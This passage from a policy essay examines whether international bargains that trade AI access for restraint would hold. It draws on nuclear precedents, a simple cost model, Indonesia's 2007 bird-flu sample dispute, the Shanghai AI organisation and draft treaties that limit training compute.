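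Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for a technology that nearly every country uses. Common standards could cover how providers test their models or report incidents without asking poorer countries to promise never to build their own models. They would do less to prevent someone from using a model to make a pathogen, because a standard for safe use doesn't restrain a person who has downloaded the weights and wants to misuse them. Misuse was easier to prevent under the nuclear agreements, since a government that wanted a bomb needed large facilities and material that inspectors could count.

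## Whether an access bargain over AI would hold

Under an access bargain, a country accepts limits now in return for a service it will want for decades. The bargain lasts only if, years after signing, the country still gains more by staying than by leaving, and the holders of frontier models still think the country is worth serving. Sharing access could make this more or less likely, and there are good arguments for each.

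### Something to lose

Every country gains if nobody builds dangerous AI carelessly, but each has a reason to ignore common rules, especially if it hopes to build its own AI industry. Dennis and colleagues suggest that making access to AI conditional on following the rules would give countries a stronger reason to comply. A country that broke the rules would lose a service that its hospitals and banks use every day, much as Taiwan stood to lose its reactor fuel.

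A share of the benefits can also make losing an AI race less frightening, which gives a government less reason to cut corners to catch up. Dennis and colleagues cite a proposal for an American-led agreement modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme for sharing civil nuclear technology. Members of the agreement would commit to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk models from non-members. But a government will slow down only if it believes it will get its share, and the June shutdown made American promises harder to trust.

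Sharing probably lasts longest when stopping it would hurt the giver too. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit because a collision could also endanger American satellites. Defensive cyber tools could work the same way. If a Kenyan bank uses a shared tool to repair a flaw, attackers have one less route to banks in New York. The United States would therefore lose something by withdrawing that tool, whereas it would lose very little by withdrawing a model that helps Kenyan students with chemistry.

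### Hierarchy, know-how and threats to leave

An access bargain might not hold because it would formalize inequality between countries. In their Tech Policy Press essay, Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI benefit sharing, on its present course, to reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China. A country that resents its unequal position may keep its promise only until it has an alternative.

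Strict conditions would add to the resentment. Dennis and colleagues mention that a supplier might ban recipients from developing competing models or require them to use only its cloud. They point to the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries earn credit for cutting emissions in poorer ones. Many of its technology transfers came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local needs.

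Sharing might also help recipients learn to build the systems they have promised not to build. They would learn little from an API that they couldn't learn from an open-weight model, so this worry applies mainly to Belfield's licensed transfer, in which the holders would send weights to national operators.

Rewarding restraint creates a different problem, because restraint matters most in countries that could build something dangerous. A middle-income country might start a large training programme mainly so that others will reward it for stopping. Malawi can't make that threat, so it would get less for behaving just as well, and loyal members would notice that difficult ones got better terms. The United Arab Emirates protected itself against this in its nuclear agreement by reserving the right to ask for any better deal a neighbour received. AI suppliers could reduce the problem by basing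 each country's share on population or income, but they would then have less to offer the few countries whose restraint matters most to them.

### When access beats building

A simple model makes it easier to see when a country would stay. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a country can either use a foreign frontier model or build its own system, and compares the two over many years. It prefers access when

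V − δrD > W − (1 − δ)K

V is the yearly value of access and W is the yearly value of the country's own system, both after running costs. K is the one-time cost of building that system. Each year, the supplier cuts off access with probability r. A cutoff does damage D the following year, and then service resumes. The discount factor δ is how much a benefit next year is worth today, so if δ = 0.9, 100 next year is worth 90 now. The term (1 − δ)K spreads the building cost over all future years, like interest on a loan.

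Let V be 100, D be 300 and δ be 0.9. A cut-off then does as much harm as losing three years of access, which might be realistic once ministries have rebuilt their work around the model. If the country's own system would be much worse (W = 65) and expensive to build (K = 200), the right-hand side is 65 − 20 = 45. Access is the better choice if 270r is less than 55, meaning the yearly chance of a cut-off is below about 20%.

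Now suppose the country can adapt a good open-weight model, so that W is 90 and K only 50. The right-hand side rises to 85, and access is the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off is below about 6%. The supplier has behaved no worse than in the first case, but to keep its customer it must hold that chance to less than a third of the earlier limit. Open models are months behind the frontier, so many countries may be closer to the second case than the first, at least for ordinary work.

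The result also depends heavily on D. The eighteen days in June did far less than three years' worth of damage, because most customers fell back on an older model. If D were 30, access would be the better choice in the second case unless the chance of a cut-off exceeded about 56%. A country may therefore accept the bargain happily at first and regret it ten years later, when it depends on the service much more and a cut-off would do ten times the damage.

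Nobody knows the value of r, because a single shutdown is too little evidence to estimate it and a president can change it overnight.

A supplier that cuts off access for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as a trade dispute, also weakens its own power to enforce them, because complying then gives a country less protection. Suppose a country that breaks the rules has a 50% chance each year of losing access, and one that keeps them has a 5% chance. Cheating then adds 45 percentage points to the risk, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.45 × 300, or about 122 a year. If trade disputes raised the compliant country's risk to 30%, cheating would add only 20 points, and the expected loss from cheating would fall to 54.

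### Keeping both

In practice a country can use both, the foreign model every day and its own as a backup, as India did when it worked with substitute models while waiting for Mythos. We assume here that a backup reduces the damage of losing foreign access from 300 to 50, and we ignore the cost of maintaining it.

| | Own system is costly and much weaker (W = 65, K = 200) | Own system is cheap and nearly as good (W = 90, K = 50) |
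|---|---|---|
| Access alone beats the own system alone if r is below | 20% | 6% |
| Keeping both beats access alone if r is above | 9% | 2% |
| Keeping both beats the own system alone if r is below | 78% | 22% |

With a cheap backup, keeping both is best when the yearly chance of a cut-off is between about 2% and 22%. If the backup cost 5 a year to maintain, the range would shrink to between 4% and 11%.

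A bargain that requires countries to promise not to build comparable models could end with less restraint than one that lets them keep a backup. Suppose a country has a cheap alternative and a 10% yearly chance of losing access. Access alone is worth 73 a year to it, its own system alone 85, and both together 90.5. It would accept a bargain that allows a backup, but if the bargain forbids one, it would refuse and build its own system, and the holders of frontier models would lose their influence over it.

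A holder could reply that the backup is the danger because it runs without monitoring. This objection is much stronger for a backup that can design a pathogen than for one that answers questions about malaria. A bargain could let countries keep any model below an agreed level of dangerous ability, though someone would have to test the models and keep revising the level. The bargaining model also treats a country as one calculating person. A government that wants its own AI for pride or jobs would value W above its financial worth, and it might build even if access were nearly free.

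### What Indonesia withheld in 2007

A country with nothing to withhold will get whatever terms the holders of frontier AI offer. In public health, developing countries have had and used more bargaining power than they have in AI.

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's laboratories. More people had died of the virus there than in any other country. An Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians feared they could not afford or obtain in a pandemic. The government argued that the virus was a national resource and that whoever used it owed the country something.

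The refusal eventually worked. In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires companies that want samples from the WHO's laboratory network to sign contracts. A vaccine maker might promise to donate or reserve about a tenth of its pandemic production for the WHO. Companies that use the network also pay towards it every year. No flu pandemic has tested the promises since, and the framework covers only influenza.

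Governments are now trying to extend the idea to other diseases. In May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement but postponed its most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their pathogen samples and raw data, which users could reach through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases and make it easier to take part.

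The Africa Group's design is much like structured access to AI, with the roles reversed. African countries would keep the sensitive material and let foreign companies use it under a contract, as AI companies keep the weights and let foreigners use the model. European negotiators object that rigid rules would slow research and tempt users to bypass the system, and supporters of open weights make a similar objection to APIs. People's views on controlled access seem to depend a good deal on who controls it.

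The negotiators also disagree about how firm the promises should be. By December 2025, more than 80 states had backed draft standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the start. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, says the EU opposes such contracts, but Buder reports that the EU's own design includes binding contracts and that the EU objects to imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stages of research. Speaking for a group of mostly developing countries in September, Indonesia said there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". A ministry with only a spoken assurance of access to an AI model could make the same argument.

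The September round of PABS talks produced no consensus, although delegations saw their positions converging (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to put the annex before the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), two years after the agreement itself. A bargain over AI that took as long to negotiate would have to avoid naming particular models, because they would be obsolete before it was signed.

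### What developing countries could withhold over AI

Indonesia's refusal hurt because vaccine makers wanted a strain that nobody else had, but its position may have been unusually strong. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding pathogens is not a reliable way to secure benefits, because countries don't share them exclusively and companies can often find another source. He proposes that governments impose benefit-sharing obligations when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, because they have more power over the manufacturer at that point and don't need to prove which sample it used.

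His argument applies well to AI. A promise not to build frontier models is worth little from a country that couldn't build one. Text in Hausa or Quechua is valuable to a company that wants to serve those speakers, but once it is published, a developer can copy it without asking. Permission to sell in Kenya is different, because only the Kenyan government can grant it. Mottley wanted to make a "kill switch" a condition of sale. A government could also require fixed notice before a model's retirement, or test results in its main languages.

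A small country has little leverage over an AI company, because the company would lose less by leaving that market than by rewriting its terms. A regional bloc that bought access for all its members' ministries together would have more leverage, provided no member made a separate deal.

Developing countries can also offer help that the holders can't easily do without. A company in California can close an account in Lagos, but it needs the Nigerian police to find out who was using it. Local authorities could confirm that a laboratory exists, preserve evidence and prosecute people who misuse a model. They could also agree not to host computers that run stolen weights. Even a small country's help is useful, since criminals and smugglers look for places where nobody is checking. A country could also withhold some of this help later, which is a milder step than leaving the agreement. If its hospitals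 lost access without explanation, it could stop helping with investigations until they got it back.

Developing countries can also bargain with recognition. The United States and China both want other governments to join their AI groupings, and joining may be the most useful thing many developing countries can offer for now.

### The Shanghai organisation and the American letter

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders, along with Russia and Venezuela. According to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, President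 Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

The organisation offers standing, which Wagner said the existing arrangements denied countries like hers. Members join as founders of an intergovernmental body, although China proposed and hosts it. Its material offer is more modest so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. If the Group of 77's 130-odd members shared them equally, each would get seven or eight a year. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement's stated aims are for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, but a government couldn't enforce those aims in court if its access stopped. China's more valuable contribution is its companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download without joining the organisation.

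The State Department responded in August by preparing a letter warning partners that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined China's, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), an aggregator's summary, says the letter was meant for 35 countries. Kazakhstan, which also hosts the international nuclear fuel bank, had joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese observers who call the American demand a futile gamble.

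The American coalition has meanwhile started to ask its members for restraint. In November the United States, India, Qatar, the UAE and several richer allies signed a declaration in San Francisco promising to strengthen the protection of sensitive AI technology against theft and illegal transfer, according to iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site citing the Financial Times. This is one of the commitments a recipient would have to make under an equity bargain. India signed within weeks of its cybersecurity agency getting access to Mythos, but it also had its own reasons to join, so the timing doesn't prove that it signed in exchange for access.

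Competition between the two groups should get developing countries better terms, because each side has to consider the other's offer. It also makes limits harder to enforce. If Washington cut off a country for misusing an AI model, the country could turn to Beijing. Knowing this, Washington might overlook the breach to keep the partner, much as it waived its nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan. In the terms of the model, a willing second supplier makes D smaller, so a country has less to fear from a cut-off, whether or not it deserves one.

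Forcing countries to choose would raise D again, but some would join only the Chinese organisation and would then have no obligation to the United States to show restraint.

### A deal between two powers

If the United States and China insisted on the same limits, a country that broke them would have no other supplier. The two have started to talk, though not yet about anything this specific. Worries about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' meeting in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two governments then held their first AI dialogue, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails and Beijing courted other countries with open models.

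In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement may reduce the risk of war, but it does not cover who gets to use a frontier model or on what terms.

A deal on access between Washington and Beijing would make limits easier to enforce, which would benefit the countries most exposed to a pandemic or cyberattack. But those countries would lose the bargaining power they get from having two suppliers. If Washington and Beijing agreed on which abilities to withhold, a Kenyan bank refused by one could not get them from the other. The bank could still use models that were already public, but these would fall further behind if the deal also stopped new open releases.

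Other governments' statements about AI governance in general suggest they would object to being left out. At the launch in Shanghai, Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Wagner's complaint about receiving standards that others wrote would apply more strongly to standards written by two presidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a UN-centred framework and criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset". The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the report, so the criticism of export controls is unsurprising, but the contributors include people from Brazilian, Sri Lankan and Arab institutions as well as Chinese companies.

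Objections from countries outside a deal might not stop it. Small countries often accept rules that large ones made, and some might prefer a flawed agreement between the two powers to an unrestrained race. But countries outside the deal would have less reason to help enforce it, and the two powers can't search every data centre in the world themselves.

### What draft treaties offer everyone else

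Researchers have drafted agreements to limit AI, and most of the detail concerns the countries that build it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards AI much smarter than humans. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using current AI.

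Under this proposal the holders would also have to stop, which the usual access bargain does not require. Countries outside the frontier would still start from behind, because companies have already trained models above the limit, such as China's DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and no newcomer could legally do the same. This resembles the nuclear treaty's 1967 cut-off date, except that anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1.

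The thresholds would affect some projects in developing countries, though small models such as InkubaLM fall far below the lower one. Latam-GPT's partners have collected more than eight terabytes of text, or roughly 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each. Training a 50-billion-parameter model once on all that text would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A Latin American university would need the coalition's permission to do this.

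Running large models would bring inspectors too. The proposal would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a leading AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Kimi K3 needs eighteen chips with that much memory, so a health ministry that ran it on H100s would have to accept monitoring. The ministry could still use the model without a foreign company reading its patients' questions, since the inspectors would check what kind of work the chips were doing. But the country would no longer fully control the backup that made access safe to accept.

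In return, Scher and colleagues expect to attract other states with security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and to use sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. An executive council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The design openly reflects where power lies, and a small council can act quickly. But it would give a country that wanted a seat a reason to acquire leverage over AI development first, which is bad for equity and perhaps for safety.

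Scher and colleagues also explain why the United States and China would need other countries to join. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal binding only the two powers would last a couple of years before someone in a third country caught up. That gives real bargaining power to countries with the money and electricity for large data centres, such as the Gulf states, and a little to any country where someone could hide chips. These countries could ask for guaranteed access, or a share of the council's votes, in return for letting inspectors in.

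How a treaty ends can affect whether countries accept it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that they mainly say how one member may leave. None sets out conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax them. That could make the limits easier for poorer countries to accept, since a government gives up less by agreeing not to build for five years than by agreeing never to build. It would help more if those countries had votes in the new organisation, because its conditions for relaxing the limits would determine how long the hierarchy between countries lasts.

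Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The notice would give the remaining members time to stay ahead of a rival that was starting to build. In a bargain over access, the supplier's notice would matter at least as much. The American government gave Anthropic's foreign customers none in June. If recipients had to give four months' notice but a supplier could cut them off the same day, the country with more to lose from a sudden break would have less protection against one. The treaty could require four months' notice from both sides, and a hospital could do a great deal in that time to get a local model ready. An exception could let a supplier block a single dangerous ability at once.
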